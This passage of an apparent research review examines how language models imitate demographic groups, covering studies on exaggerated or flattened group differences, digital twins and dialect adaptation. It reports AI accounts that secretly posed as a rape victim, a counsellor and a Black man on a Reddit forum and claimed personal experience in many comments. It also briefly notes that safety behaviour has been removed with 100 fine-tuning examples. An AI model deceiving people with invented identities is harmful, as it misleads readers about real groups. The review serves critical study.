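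The remaining explanations are inferences from comparing studies, because no experiment has isolated them. The most plausible is that political details in the prompt lead models to exaggerate differences. The GSS prompts and those in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* included party and ideology and produced exaggeration, while the profiles that produced compression included neither. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.8 27B, close relatives of two models that compressed the typical gap in the audit by Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku. In Michailidis and colleagues' simulated social network, removing party and other political details also made the personas less divided. But politics can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found exaggeration with the WVS profiles, which contained nothing about politics.

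Another likely cause is the choice of differences to test. If a model showed a 15-point gap on every question, it would triple a human gap of 5 points and halve one of 30. Researchers who tested many small human gaps would conclude that the model exaggerates differences, and those who tested mostly large ones would conclude that it compresses them. For example, Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku required a human gap of at least 5 points, which would have excluded the WVS question about government provision, where the model's gap was 74 points. But the choice of differences cannot explain why a model would reverse a 34-point difference between Catholics and atheists.

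An error in a model's overall level of agreement can also shrink the gaps between groups. Without profiles, the answer shares of the open models in the audit were 22 to 51 points from the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree with a statement. The first group's odds of agreeing are then 2.25 times the second's. If a model keeps this ratio but makes 95 percent of the first group agree, about 89 percent of the second group will agree too. The gap falls from 20 points to about 6, even though the group label has the right effect on the odds. This could account for some of the missing differences, but not the reversals.

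The wording of the instructions may also matter. Telling a model to predict an answer "based only on this profile" could lead it to give the profile more weight than telling it to answer as the respondent would. No study has compared the two wordings on the same questions.

The distinction between circumstances and attitudes, in contrast, makes the conflict harder to explain. Most of Chen and colleagues' questions were about attitudes or beliefs, where the other study found the strongest compression. Ratto's results show that topic matters, but a topic-based explanation of the conflict would need a finer distinction than this one.

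The evidence suggests that models exaggerate some differences between groups and understate others. They tend to overstate party differences when the prompt states the person's party, and can turn small differences into large ones. They tend to understate or reverse differences in attitudes by religion and ethnic origin, at least in the open models that Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku tested. Both teams have released their code, so a direct test is feasible. It would put the same questions to the same models with and without party in the profile, use both answer formats, and report every difference between groups, including those where people hardly differ.

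## Why a group label moves the output, and what makes imitation more faithful

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a few words about a person's group can change a model's output so much, and each suggests a different remedy. If a label is too strong a signal, a weaker one, such as a surname, should distort the output less. If models overweight whatever sets a group apart, warning them against this might help. If the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the remedy is to use models without that training or to train them differently. Angelina Wang and colleagues also predict, based on their argument about training text, that names should help. In their tests, names helped for some groups and models but not others.

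### How strongly each cue signals a group

Tonneau and colleagues measured the strength of a cue by asking three models to infer the user's race from the prompt, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a cue that the user was Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
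| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | Almost 0% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The models usually failed to infer the intended group from a first name, so replacing a label with a name does more than make the cue subtler. If the differences between groups shrink when a study makes this change, the model may be portraying the groups better, or it may not have recognized them at all.

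GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by about $1,240 depending on whether it classified the user as Black or White, after the researchers controlled for the question, the readability of the prompt and the race they had meant to signal. The intended race accounted for a difference of only $238, which could be due to chance.

But a cue can also change the output without any such inference. OLMo-2 never classified a user as Black because of dialect, yet dialect changed its outcomes by 4 to 8 percent on the three kinds of question, the largest dialect effects of any model. The wording itself must have changed the answers. The type of cue explained 45 percent of the variation in the prompts' reading level, so cues differ in wording as well as in what they imply about a person.

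Tonneau and colleagues found that the kind of cue mattered more than the group. They measured how much each cue shifted the answer to each question. These shifts had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, but only 0.66 between different cues for the same group. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clear racial differences in opposite directions. The models were advising a user, not writing as one, and their answer to a direct question about race may not reveal what they rely on elsewhere. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any study of imitation that uses a single kind of cue and attributes the outcome to the group.

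Phrasing can also affect the output more than a gendered name does. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once adding features that linguists associate with women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we", and once removing them. The versions with these features tended to produce plainer and less formal documents, though the effect was weak for resignation letters and for one of the four models, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to sign off with a typical woman's or man's name made no significant difference.

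The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.2 3B. It correctly identified which version of a request the model had received in 98.8 percent of cases, but the gender of the sign-off name in only 71.7 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender, but their evidence can be explained without this, because the two versions contain different words and a classifier can separate them by wording alone. The researchers also conclude that the model represents phrasing and names largely independently. Some rewrites also changed what was being requested. A model responded to "Let's compose an email together" by first offering to help, but to "Compose an email" by writing the email immediately.

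### Group information that does not reach the output

A model's internal activity can also register a group while its answers stay the same. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three small open models. They recorded each model's activity, a long list of numbers, while it processed sentences from self-described experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and from novices. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

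e = average activity for expert sentences − average activity for novice sentences

A prompt's expertise score is how far the activity it produces in a model extends along the direction e. To check that e affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the models' activity or subtracted it. Adding e made answers harder to read. When Gemma 2 2B screened CVs, adding e raised the share of candidates the model would hire from 50 to 75 percent, and subtracting e lowered the share to 25 percent.

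They then appended phrases such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions about 20 occupations. The expertise score varied more with the user's group than the reading level of the answers did. In the hiring task, where names signalled race and gender, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The study is less clear about how much race and gender changed the internal score, because its text describes differences but it notes no significant ones beside its main chart.

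Socioeconomic status was the exception, since calling the user "low income" or "high income" changed the reading level of the answers as well as the internal score. This fits the Reddit experiment, in which naming a writer's class made all four models exaggerate the difference in word length. The parallel is loose because the models in that experiment wrote as the person rather than to them, but class labels seem to affect the surface features of a text more readily than race or gender labels do. Adding the user's occupation generally narrowed the differences in reading level, which suggests that a model relies less on a label when it has more relevant information.

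### Overweighting what sets a group apart

The strength of a cue can explain whether a label has an effect, but not why the effect so often overshoots. One explanation comes from research on how people form stereotypes. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built an economic model on an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge a group by its most representative members. A trait is representative if it is much more common in the group than in a comparison group:

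R = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

A trait can have a high R and still be rare. People think of Floridians as elderly, although only about 17 percent are over 65 and far more are between 19 and 44. The over-65s come to mind because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in that age bracket.

Red hair shows how this distorts a belief. About 10 percent of Irish people have it. Suppose that 2 percent of everyone else does, so that R is 5 for red hair and 90/98, or about 0.92, for other colours. One simple way to model the overweighting is to multiply each share by its R and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent:

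believed share of redheads = (10 × 5) / (10 × 5 + 90 × 0.92) ≈ 38 percent

The same calculation for everyone else, with the ratios inverted, gives about 0.4 percent. The believed gap is therefore 37 percentage points, compared with a real gap of 8.

Bordalo and colleagues say such beliefs contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate a real difference. The beliefs also depend on what the group is compared with. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers showed people a set of ordinary objects beside a second set and changed only the second. People's estimates of the first set shifted towards whatever the new comparison made distinctive about it.

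If language models work in a similar way, they should exaggerate a trait most when it is rare but distinctive, and not exaggerate it when two groups share it equally. This would explain much of the caricature in simulated speakers, but not compression, or reversals such as the longer posts that Mistral and Qwen wrote for upper-status Reddit users, because overweighting a real difference can't reverse it.

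### The test on political parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the account to six models. They asked the models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten scales from the American National Election Studies, and compared the results with where each party's supporters placed themselves. On health insurance, where 1 stands for a government plan and 7 for private insurance, Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. GPT-3.5 put the parties at 6.9 and 2.3, a gap of 4.6 points instead of 1.8.

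The researchers express the overshoot as γ:

model's Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means no distortion. GPT-3.5's γ on health insurance was 1.11. Averaged over the ten scales, γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. People who placed the parties on the same scales also overshot, with an average γ of 0.44.

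These figures overstate the error because the models answered about the party, while its supporters answered about themselves. A party's politicians may take firmer positions than its voters, so placing the party further out is not necessarily a mistake. People who were also asked to place the parties make a fairer comparison. On health insurance, they put the parties 2.25 points apart, and GPT-3.5's gap was still twice as wide.

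The study is good evidence of exaggeration but weak evidence about its cause, because anything that made a model overshoot in the right direction would give a positive γ. A second measure divides the overshoot by how distinctive a party's most distinctive answers are, but this doesn't test the explanation either. To support the explanation, the overshoot would have to be larger on questions where the party's answers are more distinctive, a pattern Bordalo and colleagues found in people's beliefs about the two parties.

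Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the bias, since people can sometimes correct a bias once they know about it. One explained the bias before the question, one asked for reasons, and one showed the model its first answer and asked for a revision. The researchers scored the results with κ, which divides the R of the model's most distinctive answer by how common that answer really is. Real survey answers scored 18. The prompts lowered GPT-4's score from 115 to between 25 and 33, and Llama 2 70B's from 83 to between 22 and 43.

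The newer open models benefited little. Qwen 2.5 72B started at 11 and stayed there, and explaining the bias to Llama 3 8B raised its score from 11 to 17. On one question, asking GPT-3.5 to revise its answer raised the score from 55 to 294. A lower κ means the model's most extreme answers are less one-sided, but the parties may still be too far apart or too close together.

### Training on human approval

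*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on human preferences may teach models to stereotype. When a prompt mentions a group, the response most likely to be rated highly is one that suits the group's most common type of member, so the model may learn to treat everyone in the group as that type.

Suppose that 60 percent of a group prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another. A model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 60 percent of the group, while one that varies its answers in the real proportions satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. If a second group has the opposite preferences, always giving each majority's answer also widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 100. Training for approval could therefore both flatten the variation within groups and exaggerate the differences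 between them, whereas pre-training rewards matching the real proportions.

Anthis and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not test it. It also fits users who mention their own group better than it fits persona prompts, where the person rating the answer may not belong to the group. In that case, training would reward answers that sound right to outsiders.

Testing the idea requires comparing a base model with a tuned model from the same family. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that most studies that find simulated people too alike looked mainly or only at tuned models. Those studies therefore can't show which stage of training is responsible. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through successive stages of training and compared the spread of its survey answers with people's, as a ratio where 1 means equal spread. It reports separate figures for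 Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations and for all others.

| Stage | WEIRD | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After further training on survey data | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers varied somewhat too much, and to the same degree for WEIRD and non-WEIRD populations. Instruction tuning reduced this variation far more for the non-WEIRD populations. In most tuned models, average error was nearly the same for both sets, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

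These figures support the suspicion that later training makes imitated groups sound more alike, but they are evidence against approval as the main cause. The loss of differences appeared while the model was learning from example responses, before preference training. Those examples may be enough to cause it if most are written in the same careful voice.

There is less evidence that later training also widens gaps between groups. Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 70B with its base model on the ten political scales. The two gave the same placement 40 percent of the time. Where they differed, the base model was sometimes less extreme, mostly about Republicans, but there were only 20 placements, so this finding rests on a handful of answers. The base model was also not reliably better. It put both parties at the same point on government aid to Black Americans, where their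 supporters differ by 1.3 points, and reversed their positions on urban unrest. On health insurance, it placed them further apart than the chat version did.

It is therefore unclear whether using base models helps, and Anthis and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Base models are also awkward to prompt because they don't follow instructions, and developers don't release the base versions of most leading models.

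Another option is to repair a tuned model with further training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models on one side's answers to survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, and did the same for a pair of religious groups. The models then gave that side's answers by default and became harder to steer towards the other. Training them further, only to recognise the two perspectives, raised successful steering to 66 percent for politics and 78 percent for religion, well above the base model's level. By default, the models still gave the first side's answers as often as they had after the one-sided training, at 90 percent for politics and 89 percent for religion.

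This suggests that training can suppress a model's ability to speak for a group without erasing it. But the study kept only questions on which the groups' majorities, each over 65 percent, took opposite sides, and it counted whether the model chose the side of the majority in the group it was imitating. A model could therefore get a perfect score while giving every Democrat the same answer.

### Names and interviews in the prompt

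Rewording a prompt is easy, and it can reduce stereotyping. Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of persona prompt, which combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of indicating the group. All five models used less stereotyped vocabulary when the prompt gave a title and surname instead of a group label, and when it presented the person's details as an interview already under way. Both changes also made the counts of marked words more equal between groups.

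The effect on language switching was especially large. When Gemma 3 27B was told to think of a person with a labelled identity, 69.5 percent of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview format.

The improvement in survey answers was much smaller. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between a model's answer distribution and the real one for each group, where 0 is a perfect match and random answering scores 0.25. With a group label, the distance for OLMo-2 7B, the best of the five models, averaged 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 with an interview. When a name replaced the label, the distance was 0.14 in all three formats, so the interview no longer helped.

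This fits the finding by Tonneau and colleagues that models often fail to infer a group from a name. A name may remove "resilience" and "heritage" from a self-description because the model is no longer portraying the group. That is welcome in a self-description, but it doesn't help predict the group's opinions. Names can also suggest the wrong group. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people in France, including a history enthusiast from Paris.

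No format made Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 27B imitate people well, and on average their answers were further from people's than random answers were. In 88 percent of cases, Llama gave a single option a probability above 99.9 percent. It often identified the majority view, but real groups are almost never that unanimous. A better format can remove some stereotyped wording, but it does not make a model reproduce disagreement within a group.

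### Interviews and digital twins

If models rely on the label because they know nothing else about the person, more information should help. In the best-known attempt to provide it, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for up to two hours each and put the transcripts in the prompt. Anthis and colleagues report that the simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants' own earlier answers did. For example, if people repeat their answers 80 percent of the time, the simulations would get 68 percent right. The interviews also reduced the largest differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

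*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* describes a tougher test, in which researchers built each digital twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They gave the real people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, expressed as a fraction of the answer scale's range. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another on the same question.

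| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal details | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the demographic details. They did raise the correlation to 0.20, but that means the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The gain was much larger on some questions. For a sense of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographics to 0.56 with the full record.

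The added detail did not restore the missing variety either. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of twins given only demographic details than to the real people's answers. The researchers interpret this as stereotyping, but the comparison is not conclusive, because two sets of answers from one model share its general tendencies whatever the prompt contains. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, so the extra information did not remove the differences in accuracy between groups that the interviews had reportedly reduced.

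The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the studies calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, so a model can score well by knowing that most people agree with one statement and disagree with another. The twin study calculated them across people for each question, so this knowledge doesn't raise the score. Park and colleagues also tested their simulations mainly on well-known surveys and experiments, which the model may have seen in training, and they have not released the interviews, so nobody outside the team can check how much the transcripts revealed about the answers. Interviews may still be a richer source than questionnaires, since people choose what to mention. An experiment that used both for the same people and the same new questions would settle whether they are.

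Newer models did not help much. The twin study tried alternatives including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but its best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned down. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well, which suggests that the models were not using most of the detail.

For writing style, the closest equivalent to a personal history is a sample of the person's own text. In experiments by Pagan and colleagues, giving models such samples made simulated social media replies only slightly harder to detect.

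### Fine-tuning on a group's own answers

Further training can give a model more evidence about a group than fits in a prompt, but how well it works depends on what the training rewards. Training the model to predict the share of a group that chose each answer rewards it for matching both the differences between groups and the variation within them, as pre-training does. If the model is instead trained to prefer one answer over another, it can drift towards the majority's answer, even when all the data come from real people.

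The survey training in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* taught the model to prefer one answer over another, and the populations it had already flattened the most again lost the most variation. Training on real survey data therefore does not guarantee a more faithful simulation.

Fine-tuning did not improve the digital twins either. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the original participants' answers did no better than the ordinary one. Twins that ran on Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, did worse. Centaur had outperformed established models of human behaviour in experiments like those, so its training may not carry over to new kinds of question. The older Llama model it was built on may also explain the result.

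Training on community text has had equally uneven results. When trained on social media posts, some tuned models became harder to tell from people and others became easier. Anthis and colleagues still consider fine-tuning promising, partly because it could undo some of a model's assistant habits with little training data. Other researchers, for example, have removed safety behaviour with 100 examples or fewer. It is unknown whether so little training could also restore the variety within a group.

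### Correcting the result with a small human sample

The last remedy leaves the model as it is and adjusts its results. Anthis and colleagues mention combining simulated and human answers in a single analysis, and standard sampling theory shows how much this can achieve. A researcher simulates every member of a group, puts the same question to n of the real members, chosen at random, and calculates:

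corrected average = average of the n people + w × (average of all simulated members − average of the n people's simulations)

The subtraction removes errors in the model's general level. Applying the formula to two groups and subtracting one result from the other gives a gap that is right on average, even if the researcher doesn't know whether the model had exaggerated, compressed or reversed it.

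The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation within the group between people's answers and those of their simulations. With the best choice of w, and many more simulated members than real ones, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r². At the twins' average correlation of 0.20, this factor is 0.96, so 100 interviews with the correction give the same precision as about 104 without it. At a correlation of 0.7, they would give the same precision as 196.

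A poor choice of w can make the estimate less precise. If the simulated answers have 0.6 times the human spread, r is 0.20 and the researcher sets w to 1, the variance rises by 12 percent, and the 100 interviews give only as much precision as 89 would on their own. The best w here is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33, which gives the model's answers little weight.

Rescaling the model's gaps would need no new interviews, but it is riskier because it would also enlarge the gaps that point the wrong way. The median model in the audit by Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku showed about a fifth of the real gap, so one might multiply every gap by five. This would turn a reversed gap of 2 points into one of 10, and about one in nine of the clear gaps in that audit were reversed.

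Much of the uncertainty also remains when the human sample is small. If half of each group agrees with a statement, interviewing 100 people from each gives a margin of error of about 13.9 percentage points on the gap between them. Adding simulated answers that have a correlation of 0.20 with the human answers lowers it to about 13.6. The correction applies only to averages. Individual simulated answers remain as uniform or stereotyped as before, so it doesn't help someone who wants a believable post or interview from a member of the group.

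## Harms of distorted imitation, and the case for and against adapting to a group

The argument that distorted imitation harms people has four premises:

1. Models' imitations differ from real groups in systematic ways.
2. The errors are worse for some groups than for others.
3. People read the imitations or act on them.
4. As a result, others see the groups in a worse light, or the groups get worse service.

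Researchers have repeatedly measured systematic errors in how models imitate groups. For example, models exaggerate word lengths when imitating social classes and miss religious differences in simulated surveys. The evidence that these errors affect some groups more than others is more mixed. Simulated survey answers and digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, but the finding that models imitate upper-class style better is tentative. People certainly come across model-written text, and in one case described below, we know how many comments a community received.

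Researchers often assume that exposure to distorted imitations causes harm. In a paper on Reddit posts, Bassignana and colleagues warn of "severe consequences" for communities that models represent poorly, which may have a worse experience with the models, use them less and lose out on their benefits. They rely on a 1989 theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Their experiment compared texts and involved no users, so it can't show that anyone had a worse experience. It also didn't test whether readers think less of poor people after reading the exaggerated completions. Such an effect would be the most direct evidence of representational harm (depicting a group wrongly or demeaningly).

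### Help with writing, and service by class

In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana and colleagues asked 1,000 participants how they used chatbots. Lower-class participants used them less often than upper-class participants. Middle- and upper-class participants used them more for work and study, and for tasks such as editing, summarising and coding, while lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation.

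Class is only a rough guide to how often someone uses a chatbot. The researchers call the association strong, but their test gave a χ² of 67.79 for 997 people in three classes, which makes Cramér's V √(67.79 / (997 × 2)), or about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bassignana and colleagues suggest that chatbots may also serve lower-class users less well. These users write longer and more concrete prompts, and models may work best with the kind of prompt that richer users write. But the researchers collected only the prompts and did not score the replies. Lower-class people also use chatbots less, but that could be because they were less likely to use a laptop every day or because their jobs involve less writing.

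Standard tests could easily miss a difference in service between classes. Summaries and maths problems, which higher-class users request more, are easier to score against a known right answer than brainstorming and conversation, which depend more on human judgment. A developer could raise a model's test scores without improving what lower-class users mostly ask for. In 2025, Bassignana and colleagues knew of no benchmark that measured how class affects the performance of language technology, so unequal service by class is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs testing.

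*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with the same questions in several varieties of English. Rufus was more likely to give a low-quality answer when the question was in a minoritised dialect, and typing errors widened the difference. Its answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English expressed significantly more uncertainty than its answers to questions in Standard American English. The way customers write can therefore affect the help they get, although the failure here was in understanding people rather than imitating them.

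Writing suggestions can also change how people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians, and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. This supports more of the case for harm than a comparison of texts can, because the researchers measured both the Indians' smaller benefit and the change in their writing.

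Whether the change in style is itself a harm depends on the writer's aim. Someone applying to an American company may welcome a more American style, but someone describing a family festival may not. The experiment compared countries, so it is indirect evidence about class. If suggestions have this effect on a large scale, they will also make real communities write more alike. A later study could then find only a small difference between how those communities write, partly because models had reduced it.

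People can value a writing tool and still feel that it ignores them. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed 13 Black American users of such tools. They found a strong trade-off between the help the tools gave and a feeling that "it wasn't built for us". The sample is too small to show how common that feeling is.

### Research and product decisions

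When a company or government consults simulated people, the group they represent is harmed if a false portrayal replaces its members' own answers. Members may never see the answers the model gave on their behalf, in which case they can't object to them, even if those answers lead a marketing team to the wrong customers.

A model that shows too little variety within a group can cause harm even if it is right about what most members want. Suppose a city will open an evening clinic if at least 15 percent of its low-income residents would use it. In reality 20 percent would, but the model gives nearly every simulated resident the majority's answer and arrives at 5 percent, so the city doesn't open the clinic.

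The harm from a distorted simulation depends on what it replaces. A team that uses one instead of a survey loses the residents' real answers. If the team would not have asked anyone, the simulation may help, because simulated differences between groups can improve an estimate when a real overall result is available. That benefit disappears if the simulation makes the team so confident that it never checks the estimate.

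Records of chatbot use can mislead a developer in a similar way. A company that studies its users' conversations to decide what to build will learn less about lower-class people's needs if they use chatbots less. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports that features of African American English, Singlish and Nigerian English are rare in both chatbot traffic and training data. Both patterns make these groups easier to overlook, though neither shows that a particular company made a worse decision.

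### Accounts that pose as members of a group

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators made this public in April 2025. According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

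The researchers also used a model to infer, from past posts, the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the people the accounts replied to. The prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. In 42.9 percent, the account claimed an identity, which could be a job or an experience as well as a race or gender. In 64.7 percent, it appealed to personal experience, which no model has. Earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments with human replies in the same discussions.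 They also used a language model to label the comments and checked 100 of its identity labels by hand.

The way the researchers chose comments may have encouraged false identities. For each post, models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the winner in a tournament. If that model rated replies with first-hand experience as more persuasive, the tournament would favour invented experience even if nobody had asked for it. The released data don't include the losing replies, so this explanation is untested.

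The moderators filed an ethics complaint. The university formally warned the lead researcher but told the moderators that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers first defended the study as too important not to run, then expressed regret after the public reaction. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

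Neither side reports measuring harm to the people who read the comments. The moderators' main complaint was that their members had come to argue with people and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. That complaint does not depend on measured harm or on distorted imitation. A perfectly accurate imitation of a rape survivor would also have deceived readers, perhaps more successfully.

A statement in the AI Incident Database also lists the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated among those the researchers wronged. One persona was a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some Black men do hold that view, but the persona was false evidence that one more did. Enough such accounts could mislead a forum about what a group believes.

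Meta's "Liv" shows that labelling an account as artificial does not prevent offence. Liv was one of 28 AI characters that Meta launched in 2023, and its Instagram profile read "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) notes that the profile carried the label "AI managed by Meta" and that its pictures had a small watermark.

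In The Washington Post's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025), the columnist Karen Attiah describes a chat with Liv, the character in the title. Liv greeted her with "spill the tea" and said that its mother was white, with Irish and Polish ancestry, and its father was Black. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Attributing these dishes to the white parent suggests that the model was drawing on a stock list of Black traditions rather than a consistent life story. Attiah called the performance "digital blackface", a term for non-Black people adopting Black speech and images online.

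Liv told other users different stories. It told a white journalist that it came from an Italian American family and had picked up African American English from its wife. When Attiah asked why, the bot replied that it guessed users' backgrounds from their language. Attiah warns that such replies are not facts about how Meta built Liv. A model may also invent a new past in each conversation, and a handful of chats can't show whether the user's race caused the stories to differ.

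Users objected to the stereotypes, and some accused Meta of profiting from queer identities while censoring queer people, as The Advocate reported. Others couldn't block the characters. Meta removed all 28 profiles in January 2025, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) gave the blocking bug as the reason.

### Whether to answer people in their own dialect

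Copying how a community writes may seem mocking or presumptuous, but ignoring it favours the model's default style. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) changed names, roles, locations, dialect and style in the input to language systems and asked people how the systems should respond. People who wanted the output to adapt mentioned social norms, cultural differences and the courtesy of adjusting to the other speaker. Those who wanted it to stay the same thought adaptation was unnecessary or too hard to do well, worried about false assumptions, or believed in one correct form of English.

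Current models mostly reply in Standard English, but they don't treat all other varieties alike. *Answering in the User's Variety* followed ten families of open models through the later stages of training. Replies to every variety converged on Standard English, yet training on human preferences favoured matching a user's British spelling over matching stigmatised varieties. A developer who defends Standard English as a neutral default would have to explain why a model should match a Londoner's "colour" but not "the budget been canceled".

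Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested how speakers react when a model uses their language. They recruited 498 Black Americans who speak African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They could accept a suggestion from an "LLM agent" or work out the answer alone. The agent used Standard English for one video and the participant's dialect or slang for the other. Participants saw only the phrases around the agent's answer, not the answer itself, so they could judge the suggestion only by its wording.

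GPT-4 had written these phrases in advance, working from real examples for African American English and imitating celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul for queer slang. The researchers kept only phrases that at least four out of five checkers recognised as the intended dialect or slang. The numbers in the table are standardised differences (Cohen's d).

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
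|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | More from Standard English (0.12) | No reliable difference |
| Trust | Higher for Standard English (0.19) | No reliable difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for Standard English (0.20) | No reliable difference |
| Frustration | Lower with Standard English (0.21) | Lower with Standard English (0.25) |
| Sense of connection | No reliable difference | Higher with slang (0.23) |
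| Preferred agent | Standard English (0.44) | No reliable difference |

Basoah and colleagues predicted that the participants' own dialect or slang would do better on all six measures. Among speakers of African American English, it did worse on five of the six. The researchers were well informed, and several speak one of these varieties themselves, but they still guessed wrong about what people wanted. This is a good reason to ask a group's members before building a product for them.

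Members of each group disagreed in their comments. Some speakers of African American English found the dialect agent relatable, but one wrote that it "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially one programmed by someone who isn't Black. Of the comments queer slang speakers made about the slang agent, 32 percent expressed positive emotions ("I enjoy being called diva!"), 7 percent mentioned exaggerated usage and 5 percent mentioned disrespect. A setting that suited the average member would therefore annoy many others.

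The experiment is limited evidence about adaptation. The questions were in Standard English, so the agent used dialect without the user having done so first, which may seem more presumptuous than replying in kind. The task was also to find facts, and many participants expected a formal tone for that. The figures in the table cover only the 399 and 406 people who recognised the agent's language as intended, so they leave out those who found the imitation too poor to recognise.

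It is also unclear whether people objected to a bad imitation or to any imitation by a machine. Basoah and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that a program can't claim an identity it doesn't have. Researchers could test this by showing people phrases written by real speakers and telling them an AI wrote them. If people still disliked the phrases, better imitation would not help. Earlier results suggest that reactions depend on whose speech the model is producing. Black American raters mostly did not find models' continuations of other people's speech mocking, but speakers of several dialects found a model's replies more stereotyping when it matched the style of the message it was answering.

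A restrained use of dialect may be more acceptable than a full imitation. In *DialectLLM*, native speakers of six varieties compared pairs of replies, one with features that sound natural from a user and one meant for an assistant. They preferred the assistant version in 99 percent of pairs for Irish English and 74 percent for Scottish English, but in only 53 percent for Indian English. Several called the other version too informal or colloquial for an AI. The comparison did not include a reply in Standard English, so it can't show whether speakers would have preferred no dialect at all.

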